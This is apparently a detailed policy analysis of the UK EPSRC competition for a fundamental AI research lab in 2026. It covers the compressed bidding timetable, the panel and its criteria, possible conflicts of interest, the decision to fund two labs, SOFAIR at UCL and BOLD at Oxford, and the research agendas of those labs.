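| Week of 23 February | EPSRC tells a selected group of universities |
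| 2 March | The call opens |
| 4 March | Ministers announce the lab |
| 16 March, 4pm | Deadline for the compulsory survey of intending bidders |
| 31 March, 4pm | Deadline for bids |
| 13 April | Latest date for EPSRC to confirm interview times |
| 16 and 17 April | Interviews |
| 1 May | Planned start of the grants |

Because Easter fell between the bids and the interviews, EPSRC had only nine working days to check the applications, get them to a panel, collect any written reviews and pass those reviews to the applicants. It had another nine working days between the last interview and 1 May to choose a winner and agree the grants. Ministers named the winners on 23 June, 67 days after the interviews, which was more than twice as long as bidders had to write their applications.

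### How a university organised a bid

The first deadline for bidders came two weeks after launch. UKRI's *Fundamental AI Research Lab Intent to Apply* (2026) was an online form that every lead organisation had to complete by 4pm on 16 March. Anyone who missed the deadline could not bid, but a university that completed the form could withdraw later, so it made sense for undecided universities to complete it.

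EPSRC wanted the answers so that it could plan the panel. Once it knew which universities intended to bid, and with whom, it could look for panellists who worked elsewhere. It made sense to ask early because the interviews were only a month away and the people best qualified to judge fundamental AI research tend to be busy.

The survey was harder for universities because each could lead only one bid, so a large university with several strong AI groups had to decide quickly who would lead it. At Cambridge, interested researchers had until 5pm on Wednesday 11 March to email the ai@cam coordinators a brief note of their area of focus, according to the notice from C2D3.

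After that deadline, the coordinators had three working days until the survey closed and 14 until the bids were due. They had to find one vision among the replies, choose a director, write about 10,000 words with the people involved, cost the project and get the university's leaders to approve it. Other universities may have started earlier or later, but all of them had to fit the same work into March.

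Cambridge's method was sensible in the circumstances, because a busy researcher could write a short email in ten minutes without first working out a complete proposal. But a note on someone's area of focus doesn't help much in choosing between two visions for a six-year lab. The coordinators presumably had to rely on what they already knew about the people who replied, which would favour well-known professors over a new lecturer with an odd idea.

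The short window probably favoured research groups that had worked together before or already had an unfunded proposal. Groups that first met in early March would probably have struggled to agree on a theory of what was wrong with AI and turn it into a fundable programme by the end of the month. A short window may be a reasonable way to choose a lab that had to start quickly, but it rewards preparation as well as originality.

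### Corrections during the call

EPSRC amended the rules while the competition was open. The change from "university" to "research organisation" on 5 March also applied to the rules on which senior leader would attend the interview and on the limit on tuition fees, according to UKRI's log at the foot of the call.

The clarification that single institutions could also bid came on Friday 13 March, and the survey closed the following Monday. A university that had spent the previous ten days looking for partners because it thought it needed them would have learned that it could bid alone only one working day before the deadline. The early copy of the call on the UK government's grants website has only the original wording.

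EPSRC added its equality impact assessment to the call on 16 March, the day the survey closed. Researchers therefore could not check whether EPSRC had considered their childcare or religious holidays until it was too late for their university to register.

### What EPSRC knew about the cost of the pace

British public bodies have a legal duty to consider how their decisions affect people with characteristics such as a disability or a religious belief, and they often record this in an equality impact assessment. Lisa Coles, EPSRC's head of AI and robotics, signed the lab's assessment on 24 February, six days before the call opened.

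In that document, which UKRI later published, EPSRC accepted that the timetable could make it harder for some people to take part, including researchers who were pregnant or on parental leave, parents and other carers, and people observing religious festivals. It also noted that in-person meetings could exclude some disabled people.

EPSRC did not name the festivals, but in 2026 the period from launch to interview included the second half of Ramadan, Eid al-Fitr, Passover and Easter. The Easter school holidays also fell between the deadline and the interviews, so a mother leading a bid might have had to rehearse for her interview during the fortnight when her young children were off school.

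The standard form ends with four possible decisions. A team can carry on because it has found no impact, change its plan to remove the harm, stop, or continue despite the harm because it can find no other proportionate way to achieve its aim. EPSRC chose the last, writing that "potential impacts cannot be fully mitigated" because of the required strategic timescales, and that it would "proceed with caution".

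In practice, caution mostly meant monitoring the effects and updating the document if necessary. EPSRC set the next review for February 2027, almost a year after the bids were due. This was too late to help anyone who had to drop out of this competition, though the review could improve later ones.

EPSRC let applicants attend the interview by video, so they avoided travel and overnight stays and could use their own equipment, such as captioning software. It also asked teams which interview times they could not manage, and kept the first application fairly simple. These measures made the work easier but did little to relieve the shortage of time. EPSRC's main help for parents and carers was to publish the key dates as early as possible, but getting the dates at the end of February is little help to a researcher who is on leave in March.

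Once DSIT had confirmed the funding, EPSRC told some universities about the competition a week before it published the call. It calls them its "strategic framework universities", and it listed this step among its efforts to give applicants early notice. It did not name them, but they are presumably institutions that hold a lot of EPSRC grants and have a standing relationship with the council.

A week was a substantial head start in a competition this short, giving those universities about 36 days instead of 29. It probably did not decide who won, because if UCL and Oxford were on the list, most of their serious rivals probably were too. The disadvantage was greater for a smaller university or specialist institute that hoped to join another bid, because the large universities could already have been assembling their teams by the time it heard about the lab. EPSRC did not consider this effect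 in the assessment. It answered the question about geographical location with "n/a", although it wanted the lab to work with people in all parts of the UK.

EPSRC also did little consultation of its own. Where the form asked about data and consultation, EPSRC mentioned lessons from its earlier competitions and several policy documents, but no conversations with likely applicants. It seems to have written the form in a hurry, because it gave the location of the panel meeting as Caxton House in most places but as Polaris House, UKRI's headquarters in Swindon, in another.

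### Was the hurry necessary?

The competition was open to bids for about half as long as EPSRC normally promises. In *EDI in our business as usual work*, EPSRC committed to keeping competitions open for at least eight weeks unless it had an urgent business reason not to. Eight weeks from the opening on 2 March would have ended on 27 April, four days before the lab's planned start.

Kirsty Grainger, a former head of strategy at UKRI who now runs research services at the University of Bath, publicly criticised the timetable. Times Higher Education's *UKRI's three-day research grant call 'unfair on applicants'* (2026) was mainly about a £10 million competition for offshore wind technology that opened on a Friday and closed the following Wednesday, but in it Grainger also cited the AI lab as a call that broke the eight-week guideline. EPSRC had restated that guideline in an equality plan published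 in March, the same month it ran the four-week AI lab competition.

Grainger argued that such deadlines put pressure on research offices, keep out some of the best ideas and teams, and are unfair to people with less flexible lives. Grainger manages a research office and so has an interest in longer deadlines, but also knows from experience how UKRI works. Grainger praised its staff for doing an excellent job within a bad system.

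As Grainger broadly describes the system, the Treasury settles UKRI's budget, but the individual research councils may not know their shares until much later. They are reluctant to start new programmes before then in case the money is less than they hoped. When the budget arrives, they have to spend it before the financial year ends because they cannot carry it over. A year's worth of new competitions can therefore end up in a few frantic months.

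A UKRI spokesperson confirmed to the magazine that eight weeks was standard. The spokesperson said shorter periods were sometimes necessary for "external or strategic factors". In those cases UKRI expected its teams to compensate, for example by announcing a competition in advance or asking for less in the application. EPSRC did both for the lab, but gave advance notice only to selected universities.

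EPSRC said that the grant had to start on 1 May and that it had kept the competition open for as long as that date allowed. It had agreed the idea of a two-stage award by January 2026, so staff were working on the scheme well before the public knew about it. But they could hardly invite bids before DSIT had confirmed the £40 million. If DSIT confirmed it only in late February, as the early notice to universities suggests, then much of the blame for the short window belongs with DSIT, not EPSRC.

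Grainger's explanation only partly accounts for why 1 May was so important. The government's financial year ends on 31 March, the day the bids were due, so the lab could not have used up any of the old year's money. An earlier start would help EPSRC spend slightly more in the new year. If the lab spent its initial £6 million evenly over 18 months, a four-week delay would have moved only about £300,000 into the following year.

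There may have been other reasons to move quickly. Students could start in the 2026-27 academic year, and a lab that won its grant in May had a better chance of recruiting good ones by October than one that won in July. Ministers may also have wanted quick results in a field that changes every few months. But they didn't name the winners until more than seven weeks after 1 May, so it's hard to believe that giving bidders four more weeks would have ruined the project.

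It is harder to say whether the short timetable made the bids worse. UKRI chose to fund two labs, so at least two teams produced impressive bids in the time. That is some evidence against the strongest version of Grainger's complaint, but the winning bids can't show whether any researchers saw the dates on 4 March and decided not to apply.

### The panel and the interviews

Raia Hadsell, the panel's chair, has worked at Google DeepMind since 2014. According to the UK government, she is a vice president of research and leads the company's frontier AI efforts. The government's announcement in March named no other panel members.

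EPSRC normally asks outside experts to review each proposal in writing before a panel meets. EPSRC's *Role of panel meetings in peer review* describes how the meeting works. Three panel members, known as introducers, lead the discussion of each proposal and draw on the experts' comments. The chair then asks the other members for their views before the panel agrees a grade. At the end of the meeting, the panel ranks all the proposals and marks a point below which it thinks none should be funded. The chair signs the list as a formal record.

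For the lab, EPSRC replaced much of this with interviews. Written reviews became optional, and UKRI said in the call that it might use them to supplement the panel's expertise. Applicants would see any reviews before the interview and could reply to them there.

This saved a good deal of time, but it also meant that the panel's own knowledge mattered more than usual. Fundamental AI research ranges from pure mathematics to robotics, and no panel of a sensible size can include a specialist in every area. If a bid depended on an unusual result in probability theory, a reviewer who had worked on that result could tell the panel in writing whether the central idea was sound. Without such a review, the panel would have to judge the idea from four pages and an interview.

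Interviews have advantages too. A panel can ask a bidder why Google has not already tried the idea, then follow up on the answer. It can also find out whether the proposed director knows the budget. These things are difficult to learn from an application that a professional bid-writer may have polished.

EPSRC expected each interview team to have four people: the academic lead, the training lead, a senior leader of the institution (such as a vice-chancellor or pro-vice-chancellor) and one person of the bidder's choice. A bid from four universities might therefore have had only one open place for scientists other than the academic lead, although the training lead would often be a researcher too. The team's makeup suggests that EPSRC wanted to test the institution's commitment about as much as the science.

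Hosts had promised to protect staff time and recruit quickly, and the senior leader's presence meant the panel could also ask the person with the power to do these things whether they would happen. The requirement was inconvenient, though. EPSRC said only that it would confirm the interview times by 13 April, three days before the first interviews, so a vice-chancellor might have had to keep two days free.

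The interviews were to be hybrid, with panellists and UKRI staff meeting at Caxton House in London and each team gathering at a place of its choice to join by video. In its equality assessment, UKRI allowed panellists to join remotely too if this would help it recruit a diverse panel. EPSRC aims for at least 30% of a panel's members to come from the underrepresented gender.

The call had no separate shortlisting stage, so EPSRC apparently intended to interview every eligible team. It reserved the right to change the process if it received too many bids to manage. If each interview took an hour, including the panel's private discussion, the panel could interview about twelve teams in two working days, allowing for breaks.

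EPSRC was worried about confidentiality, so it did not let reviewers or panellists use generative AI to develop their assessments, even to correct spelling and grammar. This included the panel's chair, who is one of the people who build the world's most capable AI systems. Somebody who pastes an unpublished research idea into a commercial chatbot may be giving it to the company that runs the chatbot, which would be especially harmful in a competition for ideas that AI companies had overlooked. Applicants could use the same tools to write their bids, as long as they were careful, since the ideas were their own to share.

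### The criteria

EPSRC judged bids on eight criteria in three tiers.

| Tier | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Primary | Vision and approach; applicant and team capability |
| Secondary major | Host organisation support; training environment |
| Secondary | Co-creation and stakeholder engagement; resources and cost justification; ethics and responsible research; doctoral students |

In the call, UKRI described these criteria as weighted but gave no numerical weights. It also called the training environment a "secondary major" criterion in the list above but a "secondary" one in the instructions for that part of the application. The corrections in March did not address the discrepancy.

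The missing weights could have affected the result. A brilliant but badly organised bid might score 9 out of 10 on both primary criteria and 6 on everything else, while a less exciting rival scores 8 throughout. The two bids tie if the primary criteria carry two-thirds of the marks. The brilliant bid wins by 8.4 to 8 if they carry 80%, but loses by 7.8 to 8 if they carry 60%. Either weighting would be consistent with what EPSRC told applicants.

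EPSRC may have intended the tiers only as a guide to which criteria mattered most, rather than as weights for calculating a score. Its panels usually agree an overall grade after a discussion. This lets experts back an outstanding idea despite a dull training plan, which is probably what a scheme for high-risk research needs. But a losing bidder cannot easily tell whether the panel disliked the science or the management, or how much either mattered.

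Ethics was in the lowest tier, along with the budget. A serious ethical problem might still have led the panel to reject a bid, because a panel can treat a criterion as a minimum standard as well as a source of marks. But a team with an unusually good plan for preventing misuse could not expect to gain much from it at this stage.

EPSRC would make the final decision after receiving the panel's recommendation. Quality would be the main consideration, but EPSRC said it would also take account of the "strategic context". It did not define this phrase, which might include the balance between regions, overlap with research it already funds, or the government's wish for technology that makes Britain less dependent on foreign companies.

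Funders often keep some discretion of this kind, for good reason. A panel that sees only the bids may not know, for example, that another council is about to fund almost the same project. However, the vague phrase makes it harder for outsiders to check whether expert judgement decided the result, as the Haldane principle requires. EPSRC also told applicants that it might share their bids with DSIT. That was natural because DSIT was paying for the scheme, but EPSRC did not explain in the call whether DSIT would have any say in the choice.

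### Conflicts of interest

British AI research is a small field, so almost anyone qualified to judge these bids will have taught, employed or written papers with some of the bidders. Research councils therefore ask reviewers and panellists to declare their interests, and a panellist with a close connection to a bid normally takes no part in discussing it. In this competition, applicants could also tell EPSRC in confidence about conflicts of interest it should consider when choosing reviewers and panellists.

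Three affiliations are relevant here, and none of them is evidence that anyone acted improperly.

The most obvious conflict of interest is Hadsell's employer, Google DeepMind, which recruits from the universities that were bidding and might one day compete with the lab or use its discoveries. As chair, Hadsell would also have seen confidential proposals for research that companies were supposedly neglecting. But someone who leads research at a frontier lab is unusually well qualified to judge whether an idea is new to industry. An academic chair would have had different conflicts, since most of the leading candidates work at universities that might have bid. The government disclosed Hadsell's job in the announcement.

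The second is a possible link between the chair and one of the winning teams. Tim Rocktäschel, one of the professors behind BOLD, led a research team at Google DeepMind for some years while also working at UCL. The University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* mentions only his UCL post. If he still worked for Google DeepMind in April 2026, he and the chair would have had the same employer, and a chair would normally hand over to someone else while the panel discussed that bid. If he had left by then, the connection would be weaker but still worth declaring.

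Charlotte Deane, the executive chair of EPSRC, is also a statistics professor at Oxford, which leads one of the two winning labs and belongs to the other. When UKRI announced the result, it described Deane as executive chair and head of its AI programme, while the University of Oxford included the professorship. Leading academics often run research councils, which would struggle to find scientists to lead them if they excluded everyone with a university post. UKRI did not say in June whether Deane took part in the choice or left it to colleagues, which matters because EPSRC made the final decision as well as organising the panel.

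Oxford is one of the strongest universities in the country for AI research, and any reasonable panel might have put it near the top. EPSRC could most simply settle doubts of this kind by publishing the names of the panel members, the interests they declared and who stepped aside for which bid. This would take little effort and would protect the people involved as well as the public.

### What is known of the losing bids

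In its announcement, UKRI did not say how many bids it had received or name the losing bidders or the panel members. It also did not reveal where the panel had ranked the two winners.

EPSRC usually publishes such information in a dashboard, which lists the outcomes of applications that went to its panel meetings over the past seven years. It also provides the data as a spreadsheet, last updated on 3 November 2026. According to UKRI's *What EPSRC has funded*, the dashboard shows how an application compared with others at the same panel and who the panel members were. EPSRC aims to publish the membership about a month after a meeting, according to its *What happens after you submit your proposal*.

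Even a complete entry in the dashboard would not cover everyone who wanted to bid. EPSRC leaves out applications that never reached a panel meeting, so any it rejected for ineligibility or a formatting mistake would be missing. Universities that completed the survey in March and then decided not to bid would also be missing. UKRI said it would delete the survey answers in May 2026, so the best record of who had wanted to bid has probably gone. Gateway to Research, UKRI's public database of grants, covers only funded projects.

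The number of serious bids was probably small. Few British institutions could meet the conditions for leading one, each could lead only one, and EPSRC had set aside just two days for interviews. An estimate of five to a dozen would fit these facts, though the true figure could be outside that range.

Cambridge was preparing an institutional application in March, and by June it was a member of UCL's SOFAIR. It may have dropped its own plan and joined UCL before the deadline, or it may have submitted a bid and lost while other Cambridge researchers took part in UCL's, which the rules allowed. Edinburgh and Imperial College London, which also belong to the winning labs without leading one, could have been in the same position.

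EPSRC normally sends unsuccessful applicants the written reviews of their proposal but provides feedback from the panel only in exceptional cases, and it does not attribute panel comments to individual members. Written reviews were optional this time, so some losing teams might have received little more than a rejection letter. EPSRC planned to use the assessors' comments from the first round when it wrote the criteria for the later review.

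The rule against uninvited resubmissions would also make it difficult for a losing team to try again with the same project. That is reasonable when applicants have had months to prepare, but harsher after only four weeks, because a team whose promising idea needed another month of work could lose its chance to get the project funded.

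## The decision of June 2026: two labs instead of one

EPSRC had told bidders to expect a single award. On Tuesday 23 June 2026 ministers announced two awards and raised the total funding from £40 million to as much as £60 million over six years. One award went to David Barber's team at UCL, whose SOFAIR lab will look for new designs for AI models. The other went to Jakob Foerster's team at Oxford, whose BOLD lab will look for new ways for AI to learn.

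### The official reason

The UK government said the change reflected "the scale of opportunity for the UK", and UKRI referred to "the significant opportunity identified through this programme". Neither described the opportunity. UKRI's wording suggests that the bids were better than EPSRC had hoped, since the programme by then consisted of little more than the bids.

No fuller official account of the decision seems to exist. The closest is a remark at BOLD's launch event by Kedar Pandya, EPSRC's executive director for strategy, who called BOLD a "once-in-a-decade opportunity" that could disrupt the status quo (University of Oxford, *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches*). That may explain why EPSRC wanted BOLD, but not why it also wanted SOFAIR. A funder is also unlikely to voice doubts at a launch event.

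EPSRC may have funded two labs because the panel found two bids too close to separate, or because EPSRC decided that a lab working on design and another working on learning would complement each other. EPSRC had reserved the right to consider "strategic context", which would cover either reason. Ministers may also have wanted a bigger announcement.

The change was a little unfair to organisations that had not bid. UKRI had warned in the call that the process would be "highly competitive", so a university that thought it could come second but not first had little reason to spend March writing a bid. It might have bid if it had known there would be two winners.

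The extra £20 million comes from UKRI's £1.6 billion AI budget. Ministers did not say what it would otherwise have paid for, but it is just over 1% of that budget, so UKRI probably didn't have to cancel anything large.

### What each lab gets

The total rose by half while the number of labs doubled, so each lab can expect less than the single winner would have received.

| | March plan | June decision | Each lab, if they share equally |
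|---|---|---|---|
| Number of labs | 1 | 2 | |
| Total, up to | £40m | £60m | £30m |
| First payment | £7.9m | about £16m | about £8m |
| Left for after the review | £32m | about £44m | about £22m |

Only BOLD's half of the £60 million is confirmed. A University of Oxford job advertisement gives BOLD's funding as around £8 million now and potentially £22 million later. The £30 million figure for SOFAIR is what remains of the total after subtracting BOLD's share.

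Nearly three-quarters of the £30 million of government funding for BOLD depends on the later review. Ntumba's description of BOLD in *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD* as a lab "set up with £30 million of government funding" is therefore premature.

Each lab can receive up to £30 million, a quarter less than the £40 million maximum for the single lab. The whole cut comes from second-stage funding, which falls from £32 million to £22 million per lab. About £8 million of the additional £20 million covers the second lab's first payment, leaving only £12 million to help pay for a second five-year programme.

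The effect on growth is larger than it appears from these figures. The single lab's research funding was to rise from £4 million a year to £6.4 million after the review. If the second grant still lasts five years, £22 million comes to £4.4 million a year, and inflation could easily absorb the increase. Each of the two labs would therefore stay roughly the size it starts at, unless it finds money elsewhere.

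Computing time per lab may have fallen less than cash per lab. According to the Oxford advertisement, BOLD gets 3 million GPU hours on Isambard for its first 18 months, which is all that the call offered the single winner for that period. If SOFAIR gets the same, the government has doubled the initial computing time while raising the cash by half. But the government valued the computing at "tens of millions of pounds" in both March and June, and didn't say how the labs would share it.

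### Are two smaller labs better than one?

Funding two labs makes sense if nobody can tell in advance which idea will work. Suppose, for illustration, that a £40 million lab had a 10% chance of finding something that changes how people build AI. Two smaller labs would together match that if each had a chance of just over 5%, provided one lab's failure didn't make the other more likely to fail.

But two labs cost 50% more than one. To offer the same chance of success per pound, they would need a 15% chance that at least one succeeds, or nearly 8% each. So the second lab is worth the money if cutting a lab's budget by a quarter reduces its chance of success by slightly less than a quarter.

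How much a smaller lab loses depends on how research teams scale. It loses little if the last £10 million would have gone to the least promising projects, but it could lose a lot if a lab needs a certain number of people before it can attempt anything difficult. In March, EPSRC favoured the second view, since it wanted one lab with a "critical mass" of researchers. It has not explained why it changed its mind.

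### Who belongs to which lab

Five universities share the two labs, and UCL and Oxford are in both.

| University | SOFAIR | BOLD |
|---|---|---|
| UCL | Leads | Member |
| Oxford | Member | Leads |
| Cambridge | Member | |
| Edinburgh | Member | |
| Imperial College London | | Member |

The teams have different members because EPSRC allowed each researcher to join only one bid. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers join landmark UK Initiative to build next-generation open-source AI* lists Yarin Gal, Mark van der Wilk, Michael Bronstein and Michael Wooldridge among SOFAIR's academic partners. Their Oxford colleagues Ani Calinescu and Shimon Whiteson are in BOLD with Foerster. UCL's researchers are also split, with Barber in SOFAIR and Tim Rocktäschel and Laura Toni in BOLD.

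The overlap should make it easy for the labs to exchange results, since someone in one lab may work down the corridor from someone in the other. The labs will also compete for many of the same doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Their chances of success are less independent than they look, because if UCL or Oxford had trouble recruiting, for example, both labs would suffer.

Edinburgh is the only member university outside London, Oxford and Cambridge. EPSRC had asked bidders to work with people in all parts of the UK, but neither lab has a member in Wales, Northern Ireland or the north of England. Ministers said both labs would work closely with the Alan Turing Institute and UKRI's existing AI hubs, which may widen the labs' reach somewhat.

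### How the government's case changed

When ministers launched the competition in March, they presented the lab as a way to fix flaws in AI. The UK government promised "blue sky" research that might make future systems "far more accurate, transparent and trustworthy". It did not mention open-source software or the cost of AI in its announcement.

The June headline promised technology that would be "cheaper, more reliable and easier to use", and the government looked forward to open-source tools that might run on ordinary consumer computers. Reliability was still a goal, but no longer the main reason for the project.

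Narayan's argument changed too. The minister had talked about British values in March, but said in a June statement published by the University of Oxford that AI was "often too expensive, complex or out of reach for many organisations". Young (2026), in *Oxford and UCL to lead £60m drive to make AI cheaper*, accordingly presented the labs as good news for small and medium-sized firms that cannot afford large computing bills.

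The third new theme was national independence. Narayan spoke of "reducing reliance on others". The two lab directors used stronger terms, with Barber saying SOFAIR would boost "UK sovereignty" and Foerster hoping to secure the country's "sovereign capability in AI". This theme was less of a change from March than the talk of cost, because EPSRC had given the lab a similar aim from the start and Tech.eu's *UK government commits £40M to discover AI “breakthroughs” in new AI lab* (2026) had already linked the scheme to Britain's "sovereign AI credentials".

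The simplest explanation for the new language is that by June the government had two winning plans to describe, whereas in March it could describe only the problems it hoped someone would solve. The plans also suited the government's wider policy on sovereign AI, since both university labs promised independence from large providers. When asked on 8 June about reliance on foreign AI infrastructure, Narayan pointed to the government's £500 million for sovereign AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026).

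The new case is easier to test than the old one, since anyone can measure what a model costs to run. But it is harder to reconcile with EPSRC's rule against duplicating commercial work, because AI companies spend a great deal on running their models and already try hard to make them cheaper. Cloud companies have no good reason to help their customers do without their data centres, so the labs probably have the most room to contribute there.

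Even there, the labs will compete with companies in several countries that already let people download models for free, including small ones that run on a laptop. A British lab would have to offer something better, or something users could rely on if the companies stopped releasing their models.

New open-source models could reduce Britain's dependence on the few companies that sell access to models, as Barber hopes, but they would not reduce its dependence on chipmakers. Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia chips, and BOLD's partners include Nvidia and its American rival AMD.

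Ministers may also have encouraged people to expect results too soon. "Easier to use" is a promise about products, but these labs are for fundamental research. Someone who read the June announcement might reasonably expect a product they could install within a year or two. By then, even if the research succeeds, the labs may have a promising paper and a model that only a specialist could run.

### The case against: too little money

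When the government launched the competition, Capacity's *UK launches £40m ‘Moonshot’ AI lab to challenge the US and China* (2026) asked whether Britain could realistically close the gap with the US and China, and argued that it was short of capital and computing power, not talent. BTW Media's *UK government launches £40m frontier AI laboratory to accelerate advanced research* called the sum modest beside American or Chinese spending. Neither article argued against funding the lab.

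"Modest" understates how small £60 million is. The spending plans that Fortune reported in October 2026 for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta total as much as $740 billion for the year, or about £60 million an hour.

The comparison is slightly unfair because those figures are for capital spending. Much of that pays for data centres that serve existing customers, and some has nothing to do with AI. A better comparison would be with what the companies spend on speculative research, but they don't publish that figure. It could be a tiny fraction of the total and still be many times the labs' £10 million a year.

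A second objection is that scaling still works. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations* that developers could apparently spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains. If so, AI companies don't need a new approach, and a university that finds one will be competing with systems that improve every few months.

Progress in 2026 gives this view considerable support. The ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March, the month of the call. Frontier models scored under 1% at launch, although people could solve every environment in the test. In November the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%. The government had complained of "unpredictable reasoning" in March, and on this test, at least, companies made great progress before either lab had properly started.

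However, the scores can't show how much of the improvement came from size, because companies change their training methods as well as adding chips. Some of those changes are the kind of discovery the labs hope to make. The result is stronger evidence that the companies are hard to beat than that scale alone is enough.

A shortage of staff could constrain BOLD even more than a shortage of chips. ELLIS's *BOLD Fellow in London / Oxford* (2026) advertised senior research posts at up to £84,663 a year, with full academic freedom. The Oxford contracts were for 12 months. A leading AI company can pay several times as much, so BOLD needs people who value the freedom highly and don't mind the short contract.

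### The case for: finding what companies miss

Foerster concedes the point about money when arguing for BOLD, and Saran (2026) described the scheme in much the same way in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*. The argument for the labs is that finding a good idea can cost little even when using it is expensive.

It has some support from people who know the industry well. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research. At BOLD's launch, Iain Dunning, head of AI at the trading firm Hudson River Trading, called its research agenda "valuable and essential for advancing the field". John Josephakis of Nvidia praised BOLD's combination of shared infrastructure and open science.

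These endorsements deserve some skepticism. Sutskever's company depends on investors believing that research can beat size, Nvidia sells chips to everyone involved, and guests at a launch usually speak well of it. Dunning's is perhaps the most informative, because a trading firm doesn't sell AI models or chips and would benefit from methods that the large AI companies have neglected.

Past academic research is better evidence. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford published FlashAttention, which speeds up the central calculation in a transformer by moving less data inside the chip. AI companies soon adopted it widely, and it has saved far more than it cost to invent.

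A more recent example is *s1* (2025), by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, most of them at universities. They took an existing open model and trained it further on only 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. They also made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. The extra training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU hours, which would have cost roughly £12 at the rental price of March 2026.

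But the starting model came from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a Google model had written the reasoning. The £12 bought an excellent result only because the two companies had already spent far more. *s1* shows that a small team can find a method companies have missed. It is much weaker evidence that such a team can do without the companies, as the June announcement seemed to promise.

The huge sums that companies spend also make good ideas more valuable. A method that saved 1% of $740 billion would be worth over $7 billion, about 90 times the maximum budget of both labs. Even a small chance of finding one could justify £60 million. However, most of the saving would go to the companies that own the data centres, most of which are American. The argument is therefore stronger for the world as a whole than for British taxpayers, who would gain only cheaper services, some spin-outs and a supply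 of well-trained researchers.

BOLD is acting as though it needs large amounts of computing power as well as ideas. According to the Oxford advertisement, it is trying to secure the equivalent of 5,000 H100s from industry and government, nearly as many chips as Isambard-AI contains. Renting that much computing power at the March 2026 price would cost about £77 million a year, more than the two labs together can receive from EPSRC over six years.

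A new training method may look excellent on a small model but lose its advantage on a large one, and the public allowance is too small to test whether it does.

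## The SOFAIR Lab, led by University College London

David Barber's team at UCL thinks today's AI models are too alike. When UKRI announced the lab, Barber complained that current systems "often use similar underlying architectures". An architecture is the basic plan of a model, which sets out the calculations it does and how information passes between them. SOFAIR wants open-source alternatives that run on hardware people already own.

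### The team and the hub behind it

The June announcements linked these researchers with the lab:

| University | Researcher | Best known for |
|---|---|---|
| UCL | David Barber (director) | Probabilistic models |
| Oxford | Yarin Gal | Measuring uncertainty in neural networks |
| Oxford | Mark van der Wilk | Models that learn part of their own structure from data |
| Oxford | Michael Bronstein | Geometry and symmetry in neural networks |
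| Oxford | Michael Wooldridge | Systems of many interacting AI agents |
| Edinburgh | Mirella Lapata | Language processing |

UKRI, Oxford and Edinburgh did not name the Cambridge members. Barber told the University of Oxford that SOFAIR brings together leading groups in language processing, probabilistic inference, agentic AI and neuroscience. The researchers in the table cover the first three fields well, but none is a neuroscientist, although UCL and Cambridge both have many.

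Much of this team had worked together before. Barber directs the Generative AI Hub, which EPSRC has funded since 2024 and which brings companies and universities together to develop applications of generative AI. Barber told the hub that this experience had "greatly enhanced" the bid. The hub had helped its members identify important problems in frontier AI and had led to new collaborations across the country, and many of those involved have now joined the lab. Bronstein directs another EPSRC hub, on the mathematics of AI, and the University of Edinburgh has a leading role in hubs on generative and probabilistic AI.

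So Barber did not have to find collaborators in the 29 days EPSRC allowed for bids. This helps explain how the team met the deadline, and it supports the suspicion that the timetable favoured established networks. EPSRC can reasonably regard the lab as a return on its earlier grants, though a less generous reading is that EPSRC asked for a new direction and chose people it was already funding.

### Starting again from the design

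Most language models use the transformer, a design that splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention compares every token with the ones before it and mixes in information from those that seem relevant. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text twice as long needs four times as many. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for each possible next token.

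According to the University of Oxford, SOFAIR will rethink the architectures, training schemes and distributed systems (many computers working on one job) that AI depends on. Lapata called this a chance "to rethink the foundations of AI from first principles". Most university groups instead download a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other people can adapt, and train it a little further. This costs little, but they inherit the model's design, including its architecture.

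One of Barber's papers shows how hard it can be to do without an existing model. Many image generators start from random noise and clean it up over dozens of steps. A one-step generator would suit a home computer much better, and researchers usually make one by training a slow "teacher" model first and then a fast "student" to imitate it. In *Towards Training One-Step Diffusion Models Without Distillation* (2025), Zhang, Barber and colleagues tried to remove the teacher. They could train the student without the teacher's guidance, but the student still had to start from the teacher's parameters, the numbers that a model learns, so a teacher still had to be trained first.

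### Knowing when an answer is a guess

A transformer assigns probabilities to words rather than to facts. When asked for the capital of Australia, a model may divide its probability among "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", and so appear uncertain even though all three give the same answer.

Gal's group has a partial remedy. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Gal and colleagues asked a model the same question about ten times, grouped the answers by meaning, and calculated the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. For ten answers, the entropy is zero if they all mean the same thing, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.3 if they all differ in meaning. A high figure suggests the model is making things up. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect,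 this method scored 0.79 at picking out wrong answers, against 0.69 for entropy calculated without the grouping.

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and the method misses any mistake that the model makes every time. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025) addressed the first problem for systems that look up passages before they answer. They trained a small extra model to predict whether the passages would be useful, and it roughly matched or beat methods that rely on repeated answers, which need more computation.

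Both methods add a check to a finished model. SOFAIR could instead try to build uncertainty into the model itself, for instance by storing a range of plausible values for each parameter rather than a single number. The model's predictions would then vary more on subjects where it had seen little data. But storing even a midpoint and a spread for every parameter doubles the memory they need, which makes it harder to meet SOFAIR's other goal of fitting its models on ordinary computers.

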